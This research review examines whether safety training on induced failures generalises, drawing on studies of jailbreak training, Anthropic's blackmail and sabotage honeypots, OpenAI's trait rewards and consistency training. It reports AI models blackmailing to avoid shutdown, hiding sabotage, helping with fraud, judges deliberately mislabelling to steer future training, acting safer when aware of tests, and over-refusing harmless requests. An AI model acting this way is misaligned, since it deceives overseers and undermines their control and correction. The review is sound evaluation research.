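Chen and colleagues tested whether using several benchmarks mattered by running a team of agents on prompt injection with only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not optimised for, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, making the model slightly worse on the first and barely better on the second. Its combined score would have been zero if all three had counted.

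They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each scored on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then measured each team's winning method on three scores it had not optimised. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team, with one score rising and two falling.

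Two of those three scores fell in each case. Only one of the three measured the share of harmless requests that the model answered, so at least one safety score must have got worse. Better safety offset by more refusals therefore can't be the only reason the average was near zero. But in the main jailbreak run on the same model, the agents optimised for HarmBench and JailbreakBench together, and the top method improved results on StrongREJECT.

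### Training effects and selection effects

These results do not directly measure the effect of training on induced failures. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed in the main study, 74% used the model's own outputs, but often as good answers to imitate. Only 28% used preference optimisation, and 56% used ordinary fine-tuning. More than half included matched examples that differed in one respect, such as whether the user applied pressure, and these may have made the fixes broader.

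The benchmarks were also used to select the winning methods. Suppose one method closes 70% of the headroom on the first benchmark and none elsewhere, while another closes 40% on every benchmark. The narrow method wins if only the first benchmark counts, but the broad one wins, with 40% against zero, if three count. Changing which benchmarks count changes the winner even though the training stays the same. A developer with only one method to try would gain nothing from this kind of selection.

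A smaller experiment on sycophancy suggests that selection is not the whole explanation. The agents optimised the same benchmarks in every run, but the researchers restricted the training method in some. When the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning, with any data the rules allowed, the winner closed 37.0% of the headroom on a test of biased feedback but only 1.1% on a test based on users' accounts of personal disputes. With no restriction on the training method, the figures were 67.7% and 33.3%. The training method therefore affected how far the gains spread, although each condition was run only once and the researchers did not repeat the hidden test or the audit.

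A researcher could separate the two effects by fixing the training recipe in advance, varying only the number of inducers that supply the training data, and testing every resulting model on the same held-out inducer. Reporting results for all the models, not just the best, would remove the selection.

### Improvements that come from refusing more

In the single-benchmark runs, models could score well by refusing, so the least useful models would have ranked highest without a separate check for over-refusal. On HarmBench, the methods that the researchers rejected for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those they accepted. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the most extreme case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

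Over-refusal also limited progress when agents worked on ten failures at once in larger models. Chen and colleagues ran this version for a week each on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and scored it with Petri audits. On GLM-4-32B, the best acceptable method scored 21.6, equivalent to closing about a fifth of the headroom on every failure. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but refused too much to be acceptable. It did better than the best acceptable method on nine of the ten failures, and closed 64.5% of the headroom on sycophancy and delusion, compared with 16.7%. Over-refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on GLM-4-32B and contributed to 84 of 90 on Qwen2.5-72B.

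The judge rated over-refusal in the same adversarial conversations that it rated for safety. It did not use a separate set of harmless requests, so the check may have missed refusals that ordinary users would encounter.

Because Petri guided the search in these runs, it was no longer a held-out inducer. The same problem affects an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. That is impressive for so little data, but the same audit was used to select the winning data and to score the model, so the result is weak evidence about failures found by other means.

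### Learning from attacks without templates

*CHASE* uses adversarial training and gives a more controlled comparison of training data. Its attacking model received no examples of existing jailbreaks and found successful requests by trial and error. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse those requests, then tested it on five established families of attack that neither model had trained on. After one round, the average StrongREJECT harm score fell 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. The table shows the change for each family on two sets of harmful requests.

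| Attack family | BeaverTails | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | −51% | −75% |
| PAP | −49% | −54% |
| TAP | −46% | −54% |
| PAIR | −28% | −20% |
| Translation | −13% | +188% |

Training raised the translation figure from 0.040 to 0.115, which left the model still fairly safe by this measure but less safe than before. The fix was broad across three families but much weaker across the other two.

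The researchers then repeated the training with attacks from PAIR alone, keeping everything else the same. The average reduction was 28.6%, which includes the model's sharp improvement on PAIR. The shortfall was greatest on AutoDAN, TAP and PAP. The source of the induced failures therefore affected how far the gains spread, but it is less clear that the absence of templates was responsible. Attacks found by trial and error may have been more varied, and a comparison with a mixture of several existing families would help distinguish the two explanations.

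The tests on harmless requests suggest that the gains may also carry over because the trained model refuses requests that merely resemble unsafe ones. The model refused none of 100 ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, but Alpaca had also supplied the harmless examples in its training data. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, it answered only 44.4%.

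| Type of safe request in XSTest | Share answered |
|---|---|
| Questions about public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Private details of fictional characters | 16% |
| Safe contexts, such as games and fiction | 8% |

The model seems to have learned to treat fictional and figurative framing, which is common in jailbreaks, as a warning sign. The researchers acknowledge that it responds to how a request is framed rather than to what the user intends. Some of the transfer between attack families may therefore come from a feature they share, as it did when CLIP learned to reject odd captions. The researchers defend the refusals as a reasonable trade-off for closing off a common route to harmful answers. Training also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, with the largest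 losses in reasoning.

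## Training on the failure scenario compared with training on reasons and traits

The CHASE experiments varied the attacks but kept the desired response the same, a refusal. A developer can also vary the desired responses, which might only avoid the failure, also explain why the alternative would be wrong, or show a general trait such as honesty in situations unrelated to the failure. Anthropic and OpenAI each tested such approaches in 2026. Neither mainly used preference pairs, so their results apply only indirectly to DPO on induced failures.

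### Declining the bait, with and without reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The models were acting as agents, which means they could use tools such as email by themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove this behaviour. The test averaged results from three honeypots, scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, misbehaved 22% of the time.

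The first training data closely resembled the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios that gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. A judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically. Ordinary fine-tuning on these transcripts lowered the misconduct rate only to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario with a temporary instruction in the system message, which they deleted before training. They got the best results by telling the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, avoid deception, and object openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. Fine-tuning on these responses cut misconduct to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data cut it to about 1%.

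In both sets of transcripts, the AI declines the chance to misbehave. In a published example from the plain set, it weighs its goals at length and then briefly rules out sabotage. In a published example from the other set, it lists its obligations, says the measure used to judge it is unfair, and plans to raise this through proper channels. This reasoning appears in the visible responses because the researchers had turned off the AI's private reasoning.

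| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, bait declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, bait declined with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without the final rewrite | not given | 19% |

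Kutasov and colleagues also tested a variation that is relevant to whether a developer should keep the inducer in the training prompt. They wrote an instruction that makes misconduct more likely, telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and placed it before well-behaved responses during training. This lowered the misconduct rate further. The model had to behave well despite the instruction, much as it has to answer 27 despite the surgeon.

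### Giving advice instead of facing temptation

In the most efficient dataset, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the AI helps them think it through without facing any temptation itself. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act with less human approval. The AI discusses an earlier outage and suggests faster ways to get approval, but leaves the decision to the people responsible.

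Training on three million tokens of this advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The advice-trained model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour than the three honeypots. The audit is a held-out inducer here, so the result is evidence of a broader fix. It doesn't establish a broad fix, because Kutasov and colleagues give no failure rates for ordinary inputs.

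Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Of these, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) also reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its evaluation awareness. The released models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

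A limitation of those experiments is that Anthropic's idea of good behaviour shaped both the training and the scoring. The company wrote the training data, the honeypots and the audit, and used its own models to generate and rewrite the responses.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure to a gap in safety training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety data were chats in which the AI had no tools. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it was not enough for agents. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar agentic scenario, the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text about how AIs behave, including science fiction in which they behave badly. Sonnet 4 did sabotage research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

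If that explanation is right, changing the model's expectations about AIs should help even without examples of the desired response. The researchers tested this by training a base model, which had not yet learned to chat, on invented documents. Some discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and others were stories about AIs that act well. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning, which strengthens the responses that score well.

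Other researchers have found the reverse effect too. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites work by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which training on invented documents about misaligned AI made models misbehave more.

Kutasov and colleagues also varied the set-up of ordinary safety training. They took chats in which a user makes a harmful request, left the request unchanged, and added more complex system messages and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the request. With these chats in the mixture, reinforcement learning improved the model's honeypot scores slightly faster. The experiment added no reasons, so variety by itself accounts for some improvement.

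### New failures in summer 2026

Anthropic says it has used these methods on every released model since Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues did not set out to test the methods, but they searched for new failures in those models and in others. They wrote fictional workplace scenarios, had an auditing model play them out, and revised the ones that seemed promising. They report four kinds of failure, with 20 runs per model for three of them:

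- **Covert sabotage.** An agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that the project lead has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. No Claude model hid its interference, but Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 runs, Opus 4.8 in 5 and Opus 4.7 in 2.
- **Helping with fraud.** A founder asks an agent to tidy away records of a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Opus 4.6 in 8 and Opus 4.8 in 1.
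- **Coaching a whistleblower.** After company leaders dismissed a safety concern, Opus 4.5 gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a post to outside researchers. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to count this behaviour. Models rarely leaked confidential information themselves, with Opus 4.7 the most frequent at 3 runs in 20.
- **Mislabelling.** A judge model gives a label it knows to be wrong because of how the developer will use it.

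The last of these could affect how developers collect training pairs. Judges read 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refused an instruction, such as to help maintain a surveillance system, on ethical grounds. They only had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, so the right label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the prompt said instead that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used as bad examples, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. A stricter definition of the labels also reduced errors under the first prompt, to between 6.7% and 23.3% for the Claude judges.

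Other companies' models mislabelled much less often (GPT-5.5 did so in 11.1% of cases). These rates cannot be used to rank developers, because the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend and refined all the scenarios against particular models.

Several of the Claude failures come from acting too strongly on an ethical concern. This may be a drawback of teaching a model ethical reasoning that it applies widely, since that reasoning can lead it to act where the developer wants it to object and stop. The search did not compare the same model with and without that training, so it can't confirm this. It did find other failures that the old honeypots had missed, even though the failure rate on those honeypots was near zero.

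### Rewarding traits

OpenAI's study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), used reinforcement learning. The researchers first compared how OpenAI's models scored on many tests of good behaviour. Models that did well on one test tended to do slightly better on others, with an average correlation of 0.107. One common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with about 15% to 21% expected by chance. The tests therefore seem to have something in common, but much of what they measure is separate.

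The researchers chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. A language model wrote difficult conversations that called for these traits in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before a tour in 50 minutes, and the change requires new firmware. An answer scores higher if it avoids updating the whole fleet, sets conditions for stopping, and states the remaining risk.

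These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard run of reinforcement learning. A comparison model had the same amount of training on standard data alone. The model trained with the conversations did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3.

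In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. That model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the added data concerned code. But its gain of 3.7 points on a general test of misalignment could have been due to chance.

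Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked several other explanations:

- **The conversations themselves.** They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. It showed no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, while the trait rewards produced significant gains on seven. The variety of the prompts therefore cannot explain the improvement.
- **Refusals.** The trained model refused more often, in 23.9% of cases on the alignment tests compared with 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday chats compared with 1.5%. But when neither model refused, the trained one still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.
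- **Recognising tests.** Sixteen of the tests used real conversations or reports from users. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points.

The results from real conversations are the closest to a natural failure rate. They suggest that the overall average overstates the improvement in ordinary use.

The researchers also told both models to play a bad medical adviser, an instruction not used in training. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. An instruction to play a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

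OpenAI's model was trained on conversations and became less deceptive when using tools. In earlier work, by contrast, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that safety training on chats left misbehaviour in agentic tasks. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, that work gave models information about reward hacking and then trained them on tasks with exploitable scores. At about the time the models learned to exploit the scores, they also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research.

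The models' starting points may explain the difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues were trying to remove misbehaviour that agentic training had already rewarded, while OpenAI added good examples to a model whose training had not rewarded such misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues likewise do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

### Consistency training

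Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied a standard of good behaviour, either a constitution or grading criteria. Consistency training instead uses the model's own behaviour as the standard. It trains the model to respond similarly to related versions of a prompt, usually without anyone checking whether the response is right.

One version works like Irpan and colleagues' preference pairs without the rejected answers. The developer fine-tunes the model to tell the surgeon 27 because it answers 27 when asked plainly. Another version makes the model's internal activations similar for the two prompts. Other methods train the model on whichever of several answers it is most confident in, or on its own revision of a draft.

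Irpan and colleagues used consistency training to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani (2026) found in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that it can also make sycophancy worse. They trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven consistency methods. The table gives the average change in misbehaviour, in percentage points, for the two methods that compare a plain prompt with an altered one.

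| Misbehaviour before consistency training | Matching activations | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on misleading cues in reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with the earlier result to the models' starting behaviour. Irpan and colleagues used normally trained models, whose answers to plain prompts were usually not sycophantic. The models in the later study were often sycophantic even on plain prompts. Consistency training teaches a model to repeat the answer it gives to the plain prompt, so a model that already says 29 when asked plainly learns to say 29 to the surgeon as well.

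They also suggest that consistency training suppresses unstable behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms. When a small and a large model answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This measure is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's answers to altered prompts.

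When a method chooses among several answers, its effect depends on which answers it favours. Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic and the method picks the highest-scoring of three. If sycophantic answers always score higher, the method picks one unless none of the three is sycophantic, so their share rises from 50% to $1-0.5^3=87.5\%$. If they always score lower, it falls to 12.5%. In most of the experiments, however, an answer's score was only weakly related to whether it was misaligned, and training on a single answer often worked as well. Africa and Mani therefore think the changes came mainly from the style and content of the new training answers.

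The danger to ordinary chat models may be smaller than the table suggests. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama base models but had almost no average effect in instruction-tuned versions. It also had a side effect that a developer testing only for reward hacking would have missed. On a test of harmful requests, the average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

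### How strongly to correct when training carries over

Training that carries over to new situations helps only if those situations need a similar correction. A simple calculation shows how this affects the best amount of training.

Suppose that a model gives too much weight to users' claims. Let $b$ be the excess in the situations a developer trains on, such as the surgeon, and $u$ the excess in untrained situations. Trained situations make up a share $p$ of ordinary use. The developer applies a correction $t$, and a fraction $g$ of it carries over to the untrained situations. If the harm grows with the square of the remaining error, the average cost is

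$$C(t)=p\,(b-t)^2+(1-p)\,(u-g\,t)^2$$

and the correction that minimises it is

$$t^*=\frac{p\,b+(1-p)\,g\,u}{p+(1-p)\,g^2}$$

Let $p=0.5$, $b=1$ and $g=0.5$. The table shows the best correction for different values of $u$, and the cost if nothing carried over and the developer corrected the trained situations exactly.

| Excess in untrained situations ($u$) | Best correction ($t^*$) | Cost | Cost if nothing carried over |
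|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the top row, the best correction is larger than the problem it was meant to fix. It leaves the model slightly distrustful of surgeons, by 0.2, but reduces its excess trust elsewhere from 1 to 0.4. Correcting the surgeon case exactly would leave an excess of 0.5 elsewhere and a higher total loss of 0.125. A developer who tests only with surgeons would see this over-correction as a mistake.

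Carrying over helps less when the untrained situations need less correction. With these numbers, the benefit disappears when $u$ is about 0.24, and below that carrying over does harm. At $u=0$, the model already treated users correctly in the untrained situations, and the training makes it too distrustful there. Over-refusal is a similar problem, because a correction meant for harmful requests spreads to harmless ones. Carrying over also has no value if $g=0$, or if the developer can train on every kind of situation directly.

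Over-correction depends on the assumption that large errors are disproportionately harmful. If harm were proportional to the error, the best correction in the top row would be 1. The calculation also uses a single value of $g$, whereas ideally the correction would carry over strongly where the model is too trusting and not at all where it isn't. Training on reasons might achieve this if the model learned when a claim deserves trust, but a higher $g$ alone would not.

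### Whether the reasons are responsible

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the right action. Their best evidence is the drop from 15% to 3%, because both sets of transcripts used the same kind of scenario and showed the AI declining the bait. The results were similar when they limited some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

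But the temporary instruction changed more than the reasons. It also told the model to be transparent and to defer to people, and the resulting responses include better actions, such as reporting a concern through proper channels. A model could learn to act this way without learning the reasons for it.

The advice dataset has the same ambiguity. In its final step, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and leaving this step out raised misconduct from about 1% to 19%. So the unusual subject matter and an instruction to follow the constitution when drafting were not enough to produce the lower rate. The rewrite could have improved the reasons, the advice itself, or both. "Better data" and "reasons" are competing explanations only if one can be improved without the other, and this experiment didn't include such a test.

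OpenAI's results suggest that explicit reasons are not necessary. Its training rewarded responses that met the grading criteria, without supplying example answers that explained those criteria. The criteria still carried much more information about good behaviour than a general reward for helpfulness. Both companies' results therefore fit the simpler explanation that detailed guidance about what makes a response good generalises further than a check that one failure is absent.

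Two other studies compared training with and without an appeal to values. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), some models learned rules grounded in values and others learned rules that the researchers simply assigned. After further training on ordinary coding tasks, the models with value-based rules lied in 22.7% of cases on an honesty test, compared with 25.2% for the models with assigned rules. After training that rewarded cheating, the rates were 20.0% and 29.4%. These results favour the value-based rules, but the difference was small after the ordinary coding tasks.

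In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on documents about a charter, then on examples of an AI dispatcher's decisions. Adding a phrase to each example saying that the dispatcher had acted under the charter hardly changed how the training generalised. This suggests that mentioning values is not enough, but it is weak evidence against training on detailed reasons, because the phrase named a principle without explaining how it applied.

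Preference training has another problem, which better examples may not solve. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* argues that DPO makes a model give weight to every feature that accompanies good answers in the training data, even with unlimited, correctly labelled data. The paper proposes adding pairs of equally good answers with random labels, so that irrelevant features stop predicting which answer wins. In the paper's experiments, this improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations without adding reasons to the training data.

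The same problem would arise if a developer added reasons to preference pairs. If only the chosen answers gave reasons, the model could lower its loss by producing explanations, sound or not. As with the surgeons' own reasons, some rejected answers would need plausible but bad reasons, such as that surgeons must know how many bones there are because they handle them every day.

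## How to test whether a fix is broad

To find out how far a fix extends, a developer has to test the model on failures that its training pairs could not have contained, and compare the results with what the same amount of other training would have achieved. The experiment below does both for the failure in the surgeon example. A small team could run it on an open model.

### Leaving out one inducer at a time

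The experiment needs four inducers that cause the same failure in different ways:

- The user claims to be a hand surgeon and gives the wrong number.
- The user reports that colleagues and a textbook all give the wrong number.
- The user repeats the wrong number over several turns, with growing irritation and no new evidence.
- The user builds the wrong number into another request, such as help with labelling a diagram of the hand's 29 bones.

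The developer trains on three of these inducers and tests on the fourth, then repeats this until each has been the test. Training and test questions should cover different facts, so that a model can't pass by memorising answers, such as that a hand has 27 bones.

Each rotation produces three trained versions of the model, all with the same number of examples:

| Version | Prompts | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
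|---|---|---|---|
| Induced pairs | 1,000 from each of three inducers | Correct | What the model said under the inducer |
| Ordinary negatives | 3,000 plain questions | Correct | A wrong answer the model gave unprovoked |
| Chosen answers alone | Same as for the induced pairs | Correct | None |

If training on the ordinary negatives reduces failures under the held-out inducer as much as training on the induced pairs does, inducing failures was unnecessary. If training on the chosen answers alone works as well as training on the pairs, the rejected answers added little, as Erfanian and colleagues found with computer code.

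The version without rejected answers has to use ordinary fine-tuning, which needs different settings from DPO. The developer should choose the settings for every version using only the three training inducers. Four rotations of three versions make 12 training runs, or 36 with three random seeds each. The repeats are worth running because small training sets can give erratic results.

A developer will probably train the model it releases on all four inducers, which leaves none to test it with. The rotation is evidence about the training recipe, so that model still needs to be tested with the fresh search and the natural failure rate described below.

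### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the proportional drop in failures under the held-out inducer divided by the proportional drop under the trained ones:

$$T=\frac{1-F'_h/F_h}{1-F'_t/F_t}$$

$F_h$ and $F_t$ are the failure rates under the held-out and trained inducers before training, and $F'_h$ and $F'_t$ are the rates afterwards. A ratio of 0 means that none of the improvement carried over to the held-out inducers, and a ratio of 1 means that the held-out failures fell by the same proportion as the trained ones. The ratio is negative if training made the held-out failures more common.

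The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Before training | Narrow fix | Broad fix | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, trained inducers | 60% | 6% | 12% | 3% |
| Failures, held-out inducer | 40% | 36% | 12% | 4% |
| Transfer ratio | – | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Natural failure rate | 12% | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Accepts a user's correct claim | 85% | 84% | 82% | 30% |
| Answers harmless questions | 98% | 98% | 97% | 61% |

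The over-refusing model has the highest transfer ratio and the lowest natural failure rate, and only the last two rows show that it refuses too much. All four inducers use cases in which the user is wrong, so the test set also needs the matched cases in which the surgeon is right and a separate set of harmless questions.

The ratio is unreliable when training has had little effect. If failures fall from 60% to 57% under the trained inducers and from 40% to 36% under the held-out one, the ratio is 2, although the model has hardly changed. Reporting the four rotations separately is also better than averaging them. Ratios of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.7, which hides the fact that training barely helped against one kind of pressure.

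### Inducers that differ too little

A developer should group inducers into families by how they apply pressure and hold out a whole family at a time. In the surgeon example, every user who claims credentials belongs to one family. A surgeon, a radiologist, an anatomy professor and a physiotherapist would all test deference to a self-declared expert. If the developer counted them as four separate inducers, a model that had learned to ignore such people would show excellent transfer.

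Chen and colleagues gave their agents jailbreak tests that varied in this way. One attack added a string of characters to a harmful request, another reworded the request, and a third gave the model a persona to play, which a filter for strange strings would not stop.

Inducers can also share a feature that a person wouldn't notice, as happened with the rule-made captions that taught CLIP to reject odd sentences. A simple check is to train a small classifier to distinguish prompts made with three inducers from ordinary prompts, then test it on prompts made with the fourth. If it picks those out too, the four share some feature that the model could have learned to respond to. This doesn't prove that the model did so, but it is a reason to look for a more distinct inducer.

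The developer can also give the untrained model the same questions under two inducers and count how often it fails on the same ones. Heavy overlap suggests that the second inducer adds little. Light overlap is harder to interpret because Simhi and colleagues found that largely different errors can look alike inside the model.

### Searching again after training

Somebody still has to think of the held-out inducers. In a fresh search, a program looks for new ways to make the trained model fail. Li and colleagues' investigator model, which writes prompts, is suitable for this. The developer trains a new investigator against the repaired model, using the same starting point, number of attempts and judge as for the original investigator.

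The budget has to match because many attempts can hide an improvement. Suppose the original search got 25 attempts at each false claim and succeeded with 85% of them. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was about 7.3%. Training that halves it to 3.65% lowers the success rate over 25 attempts only to 61%:

$$1-(1-0.0365)^{25}\approx 0.61$$

With 50 attempts the rate would be 84%, and the developer would conclude that training had achieved nothing. Reporting success per attempt as well as per claim avoids this mistake.

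A developer can learn more by running the search twice, once with the investigator free to rediscover the old strategies and once with Li and colleagues' penalty on prompts that resemble the original investigator's. If only the penalised search finds failures, the training blocked the known strategies but not others. Li and colleagues also favoured prompts that read like natural text, since some automated searches return gibberish. Without that preference, a search may find failures that no user would encounter.

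### Ordinary use

The remaining measurement is the natural failure rate, which requires a random sample of ordinary conversations. When failures are rare, people must label many conversations to find enough of them. An automated detector can reduce this work if the developer also checks a sample of the conversations it doesn't flag. Suppose a detector flags 400 of 20,000 conversations and people confirm 300 of these as failures. They then read 1,000 of the 19,600 unflagged conversations and find 5 failures, which implies about 98 in all. The estimated rate is 398 in 20,000, or 2.0%. Counting only the flagged failures would give 1.5%, and the developer could then mistake a change in the detector for a change in the model.

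OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) divides the company's methods into three kinds. Static evaluations, or fixed sets of test cases, measure known risks. Monitoring of training and internal deployment, together with simulated deployment, helps the company understand how models behave in practice. Adversarial auditing stress-tests a model's alignment. Each kind has its own limits. For static evaluations, OpenAI discusses whether the results hold outside the test and whether the model detects that it is being tested.

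The surgeon experiment needs all three methods. The trained and held-out inducers form a static evaluation, the fresh search is an adversarial audit, and only monitoring or a good simulation can measure the natural rate. A developer who had only the static evaluation would be assuming that the model behaves in tests as it does in real work.

That assumption often fails, though not always in the expected direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents in safety tests with agents in similar situations in real use, during long tasks in which the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models behaved safely less often in the tests. The gap was largest for models that frequently misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the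 right objective or a wrong one moved its score substantially, in opposite directions. Similarly, a model that thinks the surgeon's question is a test of bedside manner might give in more readily than it would to a real surgeon.

Tests can also make a model look better behaved than it is. peralice (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs of one honeypot. When a line at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, but the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked more like a stated objective.

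The same post contains a small example of a narrow gain. On a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice had the impression that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days and used one such task as the control, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

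Ordinary use can also reveal kinds of failure that no test included. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Because the same failures also guided the repair, a good score on the new evaluations is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

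Outsiders have also started to examine this kind of testing. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the research organisation Transluce in November 2026, describes a six-week arrangement for Transluce staff to work at OpenAI and judge how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

### How many prompts are enough

The usual approximation for the number of prompts each model needs, when comparing failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, is

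$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). For failure rates of 20% and 15%, the formula gives $7.84\times 0.2875/0.0025$, or about 900 prompts for each model.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 20% and 15% | about 900 |
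| 12% and 7.5% | about 680 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |

Tests with an inducer need far fewer prompts than tests of ordinary use because the inducer makes failures common. A few dozen prompts are enough to show the failure rate dropping from 70% to 7%, which may be why developers so often report such drops and leave out the rate in ordinary use.

Testing both models on the same prompts also reduces the number of prompts needed. Suppose training fixes failures on 8% of prompts and causes new ones on 3%, so the failure rate falls from 20% to 15%. A paired test, which counts only the prompts where one model fails and the other doesn't, needs about 340 prompts in total to detect this drop.

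Rewording the same questions makes the effective sample smaller than the number of prompts. A developer may produce 900 prompts by writing 90 questions in ten wordings each, but a model that fails on one wording of a question will tend to fail on others. If the correlation between results on wordings of the same question is 0.3, the effective sample is 900 divided by $1+9\times0.3$, or about 243.

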